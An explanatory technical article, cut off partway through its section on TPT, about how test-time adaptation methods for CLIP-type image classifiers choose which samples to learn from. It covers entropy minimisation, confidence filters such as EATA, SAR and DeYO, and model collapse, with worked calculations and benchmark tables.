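# Choosing which samples to learn from when adapting CLIP-type models at test time

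## What does it mean to adapt CLIP at test time?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network, released by OpenAI in 2021, that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. To sort photographs into cats, foxes and dogs, a user types in those three names, and the model assigns each photograph to the name whose description matches it best. It does this without training on labelled pictures of the three animals. CLIP uses one encoder for images and another for text, then compares their outputs. CLIP and the many later models with this design are CLIP-type models.

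A CLIP-type model loses accuracy when test images differ from its training images, which is called a distribution shift. Test-time adaptation (TTA) aims to recover some of that accuracy. It uses the incoming test images, usually without labels, to adjust the model or only its predictions. Some of these images improve accuracy and others reduce it, so every method needs a rule for choosing which ones to learn from.

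### How CLIP turns an image into a class

Radford, Kim and colleagues (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The image encoder maps an image to a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder maps a text to an embedding of the same length. Training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) for true pairs and lowered it for every mismatched pair in the batch.

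Classification reuses this matching. The user supplies the class names, a template turns each into a sentence such as "a photo of a fox", and the text encoder computes one embedding per class. The template matters a little: it raised accuracy by 1.3 points on ImageNet, the standard test of 1,000 everyday categories, compared with the bare class name. CLIP then scales all embeddings to length one, so that the cosine similarity is simply their dot product, and converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

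$$p_c = \frac{\exp(s\, z \cdot t_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} \exp(s\, z \cdot t_k)}$$

Here $z$ is the image embedding, $t_c$ is the text embedding of class $c$, $C$ is the number of classes, and $s$ is a scale equal to the inverse of the temperature. CLIP learned $s$ during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. The unadapted model predicts the class with the highest probability, which is called the zero-shot prediction.

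If an image's cosine similarities to "cat", "fox" and "dog" are 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21, a scale of 100 makes the scores 26, 24 and 21. The softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the weights relative to "cat" are 1, $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. A gap of 0.02 in cosine similarity therefore gives odds of more than seven to one for "cat" over "fox".

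Most TTA methods rely on one summary of these probabilities, their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class holds all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, when all classes are equally likely. In the example, the three terms are about 0.116, 0.253 and 0.030, which add up to 0.40 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) out of a possible 1.10, so the prediction is fairly confident. But entropy depends on the scale as well as the image. With $s = 10$, the same three similarities give probabilities of 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25 and an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum. A prediction with low entropy can also be wrong, so the image may still show a fox.

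### Where zero-shot accuracy falls

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the zero-shot accuracy of ViT-B/16, a common version of CLIP, on the test sets that this field uses most, measured as part of the TTABC benchmark. The image encoder of ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

| Test set | What it contains | Zero-shot accuracy (%) |
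|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 ordinary photographs, 1,000 classes | 66.72 |
| ImageNet-V2 | newly collected photographs of the same 1,000 classes | 60.86 |
| ImageNet-A | unmodified photographs that ImageNet-trained models tend to get wrong, 200 classes | 47.87 |
| ImageNet-R | cartoons, paintings, embroidery, toys and other renditions, 200 classes | 73.98 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches, about 50 for each of the 1,000 classes | 46.08 |
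| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs under 15 artificial corruptions, at the highest of five severities | 25.51 |
| Ten "fine-grained" sets | specialised classes such as aircraft models, flowers, pet breeds and textures | 63.76 |

The four sets from ImageNet-V2 to ImageNet-Sketch are the natural shifts, and CLIP averages 57.20% on them, 9.5 points below its accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP is more accurate on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet itself, presumably in part because it has only 200 classes to choose from. This raises the average and hides some of the drop on sketches and on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A.

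Corruptions, which include noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, do far more harm. The average of 25.51% covers a wide range, from 13.25% under Gaussian noise to 55.61% under changed brightness. Huang and colleagues used only the highest severity, so these figures apply only to badly damaged pictures.

The fine-grained sets are difficult for a different reason. The images may be clear, but the classes are narrow or unusual, and a class's name may not be enough to identify it. CLIP reaches 93.31% accuracy on Caltech101, a set of general objects, but 23.76% on aircraft variants. The term "fine-grained" is used loosely, since the group also contains satellite images, indoor and outdoor scenes, and single frames from videos of human actions.

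DomainNet, from *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018), can test a method on a stream that switches between styles from one image to the next. It holds about 0.6 million images in 345 categories and six domains (clipart, infographics, paintings, quick doodles, real photographs and sketches). A domain is a group of images with a common style or condition. In *Ramen*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the zero-shot accuracy of ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP with larger patches, for each domain. It reaches 81.0% on real photographs, 58.1% on sketches and 12.8% on doodles. They also point out that ImageNet-Sketch and related datasets each amount to a single domain, so none of them can test a method on such a mixed stream. ImageNet-C can if the experimenter shuffles its corruptions together.

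### What sets TTA apart from other training

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) separates test-time adaptation from related approaches by the data each may use, and later work has largely kept these distinctions. Fine-tuning retrains a model on labelled images from the new setting. Domain adaptation needs no labels from that setting, but it does need the original training data alongside the new images. Test-time training adapts the model during use, but it first changes how the model is trained by adding an auxiliary task such as recognising rotations. Wang and colleagues use the term "fully test-time adaptation" for methods that have only the finished model and the unlabelled test images. This setting suits CLIP well because hardly anyone who uses the model has access to its 400 million training pairs.

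Few-shot learning fine-tunes a model on a handful of labelled images per class, collected beforehand. It is a strong alternative to adaptation without labels when someone has time to label images. Radford and colleagues found that, averaged over 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP matched a linear classifier fitted to the same image embeddings with four labelled examples per class. Adaptation without labels is therefore mostly useful where even a few labelled examples are unavailable, or where the shift arrives after deployment and nobody could have collected examples of it.

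### Tent and the minimisation of entropy

Tent, a method from Wang and colleagues, predates CLIP and worked on conventional classifiers with a fixed list of classes. It makes the model more confident on the test images by changing a small set of parameters to reduce the entropy of its predictions.

The parameters that Tent updates are in the normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a network within a stable range. Each of these layers subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each feature, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. When a batch of test images arrives, Tent replaces the means and deviations from training with those of the batch. After the model makes its predictions, Tent takes a small gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to reduce the predictions' average entropy, and the new values apply from the next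 batch on. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, the model never did better than without adaptation.

Tent uses entropy for two reasons. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and heavier corruption produced higher entropy. So a model tends to be more confident on images similar to its training data. But minimising entropy can also reinforce a wrong prediction. In the example above, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the score of class $c$ is $-p_c(\ln p_c + H)$, which is about $-0.23$ for "cat", $+0.21$ for "fox" and $+0.03$ for "dog". A gradient descent step therefore raises the score of "cat" and lowers the other two, even if the animal is a fox, because the formula does not include the true class.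 For a single image, the entropy also has a trivial minimum, with all the probability on whichever class already leads. Tent avoids this by optimising shared parameters over a whole batch, so that a change has to work for many images at once.

The results partly supported the idea. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all five severities, recomputing the means and deviations alone left an error of 49.9%, and Tent reduced it to 44.0%. Tent did not improve results on ImageNet-V2, and on one hard shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the change in entropy and the change in the true loss had a rank correlation of only 0.22, which is weak for a method that optimises only entropy. CLIP gains little from plain Tent. Huang and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 25.51%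 to 26.94% on ImageNet-C and from 57.20% to 57.55% on the natural shifts.

Some later work kept Tent's loss but changed which images it is computed on. An early example is EATA, which updates the model only on samples whose entropy is below a preset threshold, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). It excludes high-entropy samples because adapting on them can hurt performance, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024).

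### What can change at test time

A method can adapt CLIP by changing the image embedding $z$ or the text embeddings $t_c$ in its prediction rule. New scales and shifts in the image encoder's normalisation layers change $z$ for every image. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) changes $t_c$ by replacing "a photo of a" with a few adjustable word vectors and optimising those. TPS, a later method, bypasses the text encoder and learns a small offset for each class's text embedding. Text embeddings used this way are called class prototypes.

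Other methods need no gradients. TDA stores features from earlier test images in a memory, which many papers call a "cache". It groups these features by pseudo-label, the class the model predicted, which it treats as the true class. A new image's score for a class increases when the image resembles the features stored under that class. ZERO changes only the final prediction. It classifies many altered copies of the image, discards those with uncertain predictions and takes a vote among the rest.

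Methods often combine approaches. For example, Ramen, by Bao and colleagues, stores both features and gradients in a memory and uses the gradients to update the normalisation layers.

Where a method makes its change also determines how many predictions a mistake can affect. A bad update to the image encoder affects every later image until something undoes it. A feature stored under the wrong class in a memory mainly affects similar images, and a bad vote affects only one prediction.

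### One image at a time, or a stream

The other main division in the field is how long a change to the model lasts. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) defines episodic adaptation as using the information in a single test image to adapt the model and improve its prediction for that image. The model then returns to its original state. Online adaptation processes a sequence of batches and uses information from earlier batches to improve the predictions on the current one.

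Tent is an online method, and Wang and colleagues noted that entropy minimisation needs a batch to update on, not a single point. Episodic methods for CLIP build this batch from one image by making augmented views, which are altered copies such as random crops. The batch usually has 64 images, made up of the original and 63 augmented views. They all share one true class, so agreement among them gives some information even though the class is unknown.

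An episodic method carries nothing over from one image to the next. This keeps errors from spreading, but it also means that after a thousand foggy photographs the method is no better adapted to fog. An online method can adapt to the fog, or learn the typical appearance of a class whose name is a poor description, but its mistakes can also affect later predictions.

Some methods don't fit these terms well. Ramen resets the model's weights after every image, as an episodic method would, but its memory grows as it processes the stream. It is clearer to classify methods by what they keep from one input to the next. Tent keeps the updated weights, Ramen and TDA keep only a memory, and ZERO keeps nothing.

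### Choosing what to learn from

When there is only one image, the method chooses among views of it. A random crop may show the fox's head or only the grass behind it, and a vote that counts both equally lets the grass affect the prediction. TPT therefore uses a confidence filter, a rule that keeps only the views with the lowest entropy. It keeps a tenth of them, about six out of 64.

When test images arrive in a stream, the method can also choose which past images to learn from. Suppose the current image is a sketch and the previous hundred were a mix of sketches, photographs and doodles. The method might learn from all of them, the most recent ones, those with the most confident predictions, or those that resemble the new image. Ramen uses resemblance, retrieving a small group of stored samples, called a support set, for each new image.

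Another option is not to adapt. If the zero-shot prediction is already correct, an update takes time and cannot improve the prediction, but may make it wrong. Such cases are hard to recognise without labels.

Finally, the operator may be able to pay for a few true labels, and then has to choose which images to label. This is a label query. It relaxes the usual rule that adaptation gets no supervision, but it differs from fine-tuning on a dataset assembled in advance because the operator requests the labels during use and within a fixed budget.

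Researchers use the word "active" for two of these choices and do not always make clear which one they mean. Bao and colleagues describe Ramen as "active sample selection", but it uses no labels and involves no human. It selects past images by their similarity to the current one and by their predicted classes. Gui, Li and Ji (2024), in *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, use the word as the older field of active learning does, for a system that chooses which examples someone should label. In their formal definition, an algorithm selects samples from each arriving batch and an oracle labels them, up to a fixed total budget. The oracle is typically a human annotator, although the definition also allows an automatic signal. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) uses the word in the same sense. Its motivation is that adaptation without labels can become unstable over long streams as errors accumulate, and a small amount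 of true supervision can steady it.

The distinction matters because the two senses can favour opposite images. Label-free methods usually prefer low-entropy images, because they have only the model's own answers to learn from and confident answers are more often right. Gui and colleagues send high-entropy images to the annotator, reasoning that these lie furthest from the training data. A blurred picture that Tent's successors would discard may therefore be the most useful one to label.

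All of this assumes that nobody is using the test images to attack the model. An adversarial image is one that somebody has slightly altered to make the model misclassify it. In test-time poisoning, an attacker adds images to the stream that are crafted so that adapting to them worsens the model's predictions on other people's images.

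## Why do some samples harm the model, and how do confidence filters exclude them?

Entropy minimisation updates the model slightly on every image it learns from, and some updates make later predictions worse. The harm an image can do depends on which class its update favours and how large the update is. A short calculus derivation gives both for a two-class model.

### The entropy gradient for two classes

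Let $l_0$ and $l_1$ be the scores of the two classes before the softmax, also known as logits, and let $d = l_1 - l_0$ be the gap between them. Then $p_1 = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ and $p_0 = 1 - p_1$. If $l_1$ rises slightly, $p_1$ rises and $p_0$ falls, both at the rate $p_0 p_1$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial l_1} = -(\ln p_1 + 1)\,p_0p_1 + (\ln p_0 + 1)\,p_0p_1 = -d\,p_0\,p_1$$

because $\ln p_1 - \ln p_0 = d$. The derivative with respect to $l_0$ has the same size and the opposite sign. Bao and colleagues derive this result in their analysis of Ramen, and it is the two-class case of the general formula $-p_c(\ln p_c + H)$.

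Gradient descent moves against the gradient. If class 1 leads, $d$ is positive and a step raises $l_1$ and lowers $l_0$. If class 0 leads, the step does the reverse. So descent always pushes towards the model's current guess, whether that guess is right or wrong. The strength of the push depends only on the gap:

| Gap $d$ | Probability of the leading class | Entropy (nats) | Gradient size $d\,p_0p_1$ |
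|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The push is weak when the two classes are almost equally likely, because $d$ is small, and when the model is nearly certain, because $p_0p_1$ is small. It is strongest at a gap of about 1.54, which at CLIP's scale of 100 is a difference of only 0.0154 in cosine similarity.

With two classes, uncertain samples are harmless because they barely move the scores, but with many classes they can move them strongly. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the leading class out of 1,000 and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over the remaining 999. This prediction is very uncertain, with an entropy of 5.45 nats, or 79% of the maximum. Yet the general formula gives a gradient of $-1.27$ for the leading class, more than five times the two-class peak.

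The gradient above is with respect to the scores, but adaptation changes parameters inside the network. How strongly those parameters affect the scores varies from image to image, and a formula for the entropy alone cannot capture that. The two-class case shows which way the gradient pushes the scores, but researchers have to measure whether uncertain images produce large or damaging parameter updates.

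### How errors build on themselves

Suppose a model gives a picture of a fox a probability of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "fox", so the score for "cat" is higher by $d = 0.2$. An entropy descent step of size $\eta$, taken directly on the two scores, widens this gap by $2\eta\,d\,p_0p_1$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two probabilities. With $\eta = 0.5$, ten such steps widen the gap from 0.2 to 1.49 and raise the probability of "cat" from 55% to 82%, without any new information about the animal. Each step widens the gap by more than the last until the gap reaches 1.54.

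Online methods usually take one step per batch, so a single fox image would not get ten steps. But the steps change shared parameters, so ten similar foxes misclassified as "cat" could have much the same effect as ten steps on one. By the time the model processed the later ones, it would already be more biased towards "cat".

Errors can also spread to images that have little in common with the ones that caused them. Bao and colleagues analyse a simplified two-class model in which a single normalisation layer produces the image embedding. Entropy minimisation moves the layer's shift $\beta$ along the difference between the two text embeddings, in proportion to the batch average of $d\,p_0p_1$, where $d$ is the signed gap between an image's two logits and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are its class probabilities. These contributions cancel if the model assigns half the images to each class with similar confidence.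 But if it labels eight out of ten images "cat" and two "fox", all with a gap of 1.54, the average is 0.13 in favour of "cat". Because the layer adds $\beta$ to every image embedding, all later images move towards "cat", including clear pictures of foxes. The extra "cat" predictions then skew the next batch further. This is one reason some methods store past images in class-balanced memories.

If this process goes far enough, the model collapses and assigns almost every image to the same class. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* when they used Tent to adapt a ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, to images with Gaussian noise. At the highest of five noise severities, the gradient norm rose suddenly as the collapse began and then fell almost to zero. At the middle severity, the norm stayed within a stable range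 and the model kept working.

The two-class formula predicts the final drop to zero. A model that gives one class nearly all the probability for every image has almost no entropy left to minimise, so the loss provides no gradient to undo the damage. Averaging over a batch rules out the trivial solution for a single image, but it still allows the model to predict the same class for every image.

Niu and colleagues traced part of the instability to batch normalisation, which computes means and deviations across the batch. A mixture of corruptions, a very small batch or a run of images from one class distorts these statistics. Group normalisation and layer normalisation avoid this problem by computing them within each image, but models that use them can still collapse. On a stream mixing 15 corruptions at the highest severity, Tent reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation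 from 18.0% to 2.3%, and that of a vision transformer with layer normalisation from 29.9% to 16.5%. At the middle severity, Tent raised the same transformer's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2%.

CLIP's transformer image encoders use layer normalisation, while its ResNet encoders use batch normalisation. Huang and colleagues tested BATCLIP, which adapts the normalisation layers of both the image and the text encoder. On ImageNet-C, it raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 25.51% to 30.91% but lowered that of CLIP's ResNet-50 from 11.26% to 3.20%. This fits the earlier finding, although the two encoders differ in more than their normalisation.

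### Prompt tuning without resets

Collapse doesn't require normalisation layers. TPT adapts only its prompt and normally restores it after each image. Huang and colleagues removed this reset, so the changes accumulated over ImageNet-A, using ViT-B/16. They recorded accuracy in consecutive windows of 500 images.

In the first window TPT reached 50.6%, slightly above the zero-shot accuracy of 47.87% on the whole set. Its accuracy then fell to 41.2%, 17.4%, 10.8% and 8.8% in the next four windows, and was 3.3% in the fifteenth and last. (The paper's main text puts the fall below 10% within four windows, but its table shows it in the fifth.) When the prompt was restored at regular intervals, longer intervals led to worse degradation.

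TPT's confidence filter did not prevent this. It ranks an image's views against each other and always keeps about six of the 64, even if all of them are wrong, so it cannot skip an image.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether wrong evidence was the cause. For each image, they used the true label to find the views that the model classified correctly, and adapted the model only on those. The loss was still entropy, so the labels affected only the choice of views. They also replaced a fraction of these views with misclassified ones from the same image.

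| Views used for adaptation | First window (%) | Second window (%) | Last window (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TPT, no labels | 50.6 | 41.2 | 3.3 |
| Only correct views | 64.1 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| 10% replaced | 63.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 |
| 20% replaced | 64.2 | 62.6 | 63.6 |
| 50% replaced | 29.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The high accuracies in the middle rows are not a fair measure of performance, because the labels influenced which views were chosen. Adaptation without resets stayed stable for 7,500 images when the evidence was correct, and even when 20% of it was wrong, but it collapsed almost immediately when 50% was wrong. So updates can accumulate without causing collapse, as long as the filter keeps the share of wrong evidence below some threshold, which was between 20% and 50% in this experiment. The threshold may well differ for other methods and datasets.

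### EATA: skip uncertain and repetitive images

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced EATA (Efficient Anti-forgetting Test-time Adaptation), which includes the filter that most later work starts from. Niu, Wu and colleagues first sorted noisy ImageNet-C images by the entropy of a ResNet-50's predictions. They then ran Tent on only the lowest-entropy or only the highest-entropy images and measured the adapted model's accuracy on all the images. Low-entropy images contributed more to the improvement, and adding images with very high entropy reduced accuracy.

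EATA therefore sets a threshold $E_0 = 0.4 \ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, and skips any image whose entropy $H$ exceeds it. The remaining images get a weight of $\exp(E_0 - H)$, so more confident ones count for more.

With three classes, the threshold is $0.4 \times 1.099 = 0.439$. The picture with cosine similarities of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21 to "cat", "fox" and "dog" had an entropy of 0.40, so EATA keeps it, with a weight of $\exp(0.04) = 1.04$. If its similarity to "fox" had been 0.01 higher, at 0.25, the probabilities would have been 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005 and the entropy 0.61, and EATA would have skipped it.

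The threshold becomes much more permissive as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes it is 2.76 nats, so an image whose prediction is spread evenly over 15 classes still passes, with an entropy of 2.71. However, that image gets a weight close to 1, while one with a fully confident prediction gets almost 16, so in practice much of the selection comes from the weights.

EATA also skips redundant images. It keeps a running average of the probability vectors of the images it has learned from, giving each new batch a weight of 0.1. It learns from a new image only if the cosine similarity between that image's probability vector and this average is below a limit, set to 0.05 for ImageNet. Because EATA compares predictions rather than pictures, two very different photographs of foxes count as similar.

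Niu and colleagues present EATA's similarity test mainly as a way to save computation, but it also helps against skew by skipping samples from classes that the model already predicts too often. If the running average of predictions were spread evenly over 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction would have a similarity of 0.032 to it and would pass. If one class had twice its even share, a confident prediction of that class would have a similarity of 0.063, and EATA would skip it.

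On Gaussian noise at the highest severity, Tent had an error of 71.6% after learning from all 50,000 images. EATA's entropy threshold and weights lowered the error to 65.7% with 26,694 images, and its redundancy test lowered it to 65.0% with 19,121. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from the confidence filter and its weights. Thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5 times $\ln C$ worked best, because lower thresholds left too few images to learn from and higher ones let in harmful images. EATA was only slightly faster than Tent, at 102 seconds against 113, because it ran every image through the model once to decide which to keep, then ran those images through again to compute their gradients.

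Results from EATA-C, a later method in the same line of work, suggest that selection matters less for accuracy when the loss is better. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) introduces the method, which adds a loss that rewards consistent predictions. With this loss alone and no selection, a vision transformer reached 65.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C. The full method, with selection and two further components, reached 65.9% while updating on only about 32,000 of the 50,000 images.

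Separately from its filter, EATA has an "anti-forgetting" penalty on changes to the parameters that matter most for ordinary images. It estimates their importance beforehand from about 2,000 unlabelled images that resemble the training data. When Niu and colleagues ran the methods through one corruption after another without resetting, Tent's accuracy fell to zero after the first three types, on both corrupted and clean images. EATA stayed close to its original accuracy on clean images. The test combined the filter and the penalty, so it doesn't show that the filter alone would have been enough.

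A filter also can't repair a model whose batch statistics are wrong. When images arrived one at a time, both Tent and EATA without the penalty lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 2.2% to 0.1%. Computing the statistics over a sliding window of 64 recent images raised the accuracy of EATA without the penalty to 32.4%.

### SAR: limit the damage from what gets through

SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation) comes from the 2023 study of collapse. A burst of large gradients preceded the collapse, so Niu and colleagues considered discarding images with large gradients or capping the gradients. Neither was practical, because the typical gradient size varied between models and between corruptions. A cap low enough to prevent collapse left almost no improvement over the unadapted model, and a higher cap did not prevent it.

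Entropy is easier to threshold than gradient size, since it lies between zero and $\ln C$. Niu and colleagues plotted gradient size against entropy and found that an entropy limit removes some images with large gradients, along with others whose predictions are unreliable. Images with large gradients but low entropy still pass the filter. SAR uses EATA's threshold of $0.4 \ln C$ and then tries to make the model less sensitive to the remaining images with large gradients.

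It does so by minimising the worst entropy in a small neighbourhood of the current parameters $\Theta$:

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} H(x;\, \Theta + \epsilon)$$

SAR computes the entropy gradient and moves the parameters a distance $\rho = 0.05$ in the direction that increases the entropy fastest. It computes the gradient again at that point and uses this second gradient to update the original parameters. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the loss, so a bad update does less damage.

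SAR's last component is a reset, which tracks a running average of the entropy and restores the original parameters if the average becomes very small. Although SAR prefers low-entropy images, it treats a very low average as a sign of collapse because a collapsed model is extremely confident about every image. Every image then passes the confidence filter, so a separate mechanism has to detect the collapse.

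Niu and colleagues measured each component on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with the images arriving in class order, which is about the hardest arrangement for an online method:

| Components | Transformer, average accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, average accuracy (%) | Transformer, snow only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation alone | 47.6 | 24.6 | 10.1 |
| With the confidence filter | 53.1 | 31.7 | 13.3 |
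| With sharpness-aware updates as well | 54.5 | 37.0 | 19.7 |
| With resets as well | 58.2 | 37.0 | 49.1 |

On average, the filter brought the largest single improvement for both the transformer, which has layer normalisation, and the ResNet-50, which has group normalisation. On snow and frost, however, the filter and the sharpness-aware updates did very little, and only the reset helped substantially. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a follow-up to SAR, reports that the filter and the sharpness-aware updates together keep gradients within a normal range, and it lists the transformer on snow and frost as the exceptions to stable adaptation.

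### DeYO: check whether the object's shape matters

Both EATA and SAR assume that a confident prediction is probably a good one to learn from. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tests this assumption on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the type of bird usually but not always matches the background. A model trained on it can learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. In the group where the unadapted model did worst, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps showed that the model relied more on the background when it was confidently wrong. Adapting the model with entropy-based methods lowered its accuracy on this group.

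The paper's explanation uses a linear classifier with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Let $v(x)$ be the vector of an image's features and $\hat y$ the predicted class. An image is harmful if learning from it brings the average scores of the two classes closer together, and under entropy minimisation that happens when

$$\hat y \; v(x) \cdot \big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid +1] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid -1]\big) < 0$$

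where the expectations are over the test images of each class. The condition asks whether the features behind the prediction still go with the predicted class in the new data.

Suppose there are two features, shape and background, and the classifier gives each a weight of 5. In the test images, shape is on average 0.4 higher for class $+1$, as in training, but background is now 0.6 lower. One image has a shape value of 0.9 and a background value of 0.3, and another has these values reversed. Both get a score of 6 and a probability of 99.8% for class $+1$, so their entropy is identical and no entropy threshold can separate them. Yet learning from the image dominated by shape helps, because the expression equals $0.9 \times 0.4 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = +0.18$, while learning from the one dominated by background does harm, because the expression equals $0.3 \times 0.4 - 0.9 \times 0.6 = -0.42$.

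DeYO (Destroy Your Object) supplements entropy filtering with a test of whether a prediction depends on the object's shape. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them, and classifies the result. This breaks up the shape but preserves colours and local detail. DeYO then computes how far the probability of the originally predicted class has dropped. If it falls from 0.88 to 0.30, the drop is 0.58, and the prediction evidently depended on the shape. If it falls only to 0.80, the prediction was probably based on something else. DeYO learns from an image only if its entropy is low enough and the drop is large enough, and it gives more weight to images with lower entropy and larger drops. On the worst group in Waterbirds, DeYO performed better than the unadapted model, whereas earlier methods had performed worse than it.

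DeYO's extra test requires one more forward pass per image and assumes that shape identifies the class. This assumption is reasonable for birds but less so for textures or satellite images of farmland, where shuffled patches may look much like the original and DeYO would presumably discard correct predictions.

### The same methods on CLIP

All the experiments above with EATA, SAR and DeYO used conventional classifiers. In 2026 Huang and colleagues applied Tent, SAR and DeYO to CLIP's ViT-B/16. They adapted only normalisation layers, kept the learning rate the same, and set the threshold to $0.4 \ln C$ for SAR and $0.5 \ln C$ for DeYO. They did not include EATA in this comparison.

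| Method | ImageNet-C (%) | Natural shifts (%) | Fine-grained sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 25.51 | 57.20 | 63.76 |
| Tent | 26.94 | 57.55 | 64.29 |
| SAR | 31.62 | 57.47 | 63.93 |
| DeYO | 34.98 | 57.86 | 64.33 |

On corrupted images, Tent gains 1.4 points over zero-shot CLIP, SAR gains 6.1 and DeYO gains 9.5. DeYO had the highest corruption accuracy of all the adaptation methods in Huang and colleagues' study of ViT-B/16. On natural shifts and fine-grained classes, all three methods stay within a point of the unadapted model, and SAR does slightly worse than Tent. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to the normalisation layers, which control the low-level statistics that noise and blur change, whereas a sketch or an unfamiliar aircraft poses a different kind of problem. Selecting better samples can't add much if the updated parameters have little to do with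 the shift.

The table compares whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. SAR also has sharpness-aware updates and resets, and DeYO has its own weights and a looser threshold. The advantage over Tent also varies between tests. Bao and colleagues ran Tent and SAR on streams that mixed 15 corruptions. SAR was ahead by 69.1% to 66.9% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and by 42.7% to 41.2% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. On ImageNet-C with the larger ViT-L/14 model, Tent reached 46.7% and SAR 46.6%. A larger model that makes fewer mistakes may leave less for a filter to exclude, but this comparison can't confirm it because the datasets also differ.

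### Confidence and correctness

Waterbirds provides strong evidence against confidence filters, though it is only one dataset. Huang and colleagues report evidence that appears to strongly support the filters. Across batches of test images, they found a correlation of $-0.929$ between CLIP's entropy and accuracy, so batches with lower entropy were usually more accurate. The highest class probability, another measure of confidence, had a correlation of 0.916 with accuracy. They conclude that the choice of measure matters less than whether it tracks correctness.

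But a filter has to choose between individual images, and a correlation across batches is weak evidence of how well it can do that. In a hypothetical stream, image quality changes from batch to batch, so that expected accuracy ranges evenly from 20% to 80%. Every image in a batch has the same entropy, which falls steadily as expected accuracy rises, so entropy gives no information about which predictions within a batch are right. With batches of 64 images, the correlation between entropy and measured accuracy would still be about $-0.95$. Across single images it would be only about $-0.35$, all of it due to differences between batches. A correlation like $-0.929$ is therefore compatible with a filter that can detect a bad batch but cannot pick out the bad images in it.

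Real models are better than this imaginary one. EATA's sorting experiment shows that low-entropy images are more useful to learn from, even when all the images have the same corruption at the same severity, and Wang and colleagues had found that low-entropy predictions are more often correct. A confidence filter should therefore improve the average quality of the evidence on common corruptions. It doesn't guarantee that any one image is useful, and it can make results worse for a group of images whose confident predictions rely on a misleading background. It also doesn't protect against images that someone has crafted to produce confident predictions.

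The correlation between entropy and accuracy also depends on the state of the model. Low entropy usually accompanies high accuracy, but after a collapse, entropy and accuracy are both close to zero. A monitor that treated low average entropy as a good sign would report its best values when the model had stopped working. SAR's reset avoids this error by treating extremely low average entropy as a failure, but the operator has to choose the threshold in advance. Huang and colleagues set it at 0.2 for CLIP.

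## How is a single image adapted, and when is it better left alone?

Episodic methods reset the model after every image, which prevents collapse but leaves them only one image to learn from. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (TPT; Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) brought this approach to CLIP. Many later episodic methods keep TPT's augmented views and confidence filter and change only the steps that follow.

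### TPT step by step

TPT starts from the prompt "a photo of a", which enters the text encoder as four adjustable vectors. It then processes each test image as follows:

1. Make 63 random crops of the image and resize them, which gives 64 views with the original.
2. Compute the class probabilities of every view, and the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the tenth of the views with the lowest entropy (six of the 64) and average their probabilities.
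4. Take one gradient step on the four vectors to reduce the entropy of that average.
5. Classify the original image with the new prompt.
6. Restore the old prompt.

If $S$ is the set of kept views and $p_c^{(i)}$ is the probability of class $c$ for view $i$, the loss in step 4 is

$$L = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c, \qquad \bar p_c = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p_c^{(i)}$$

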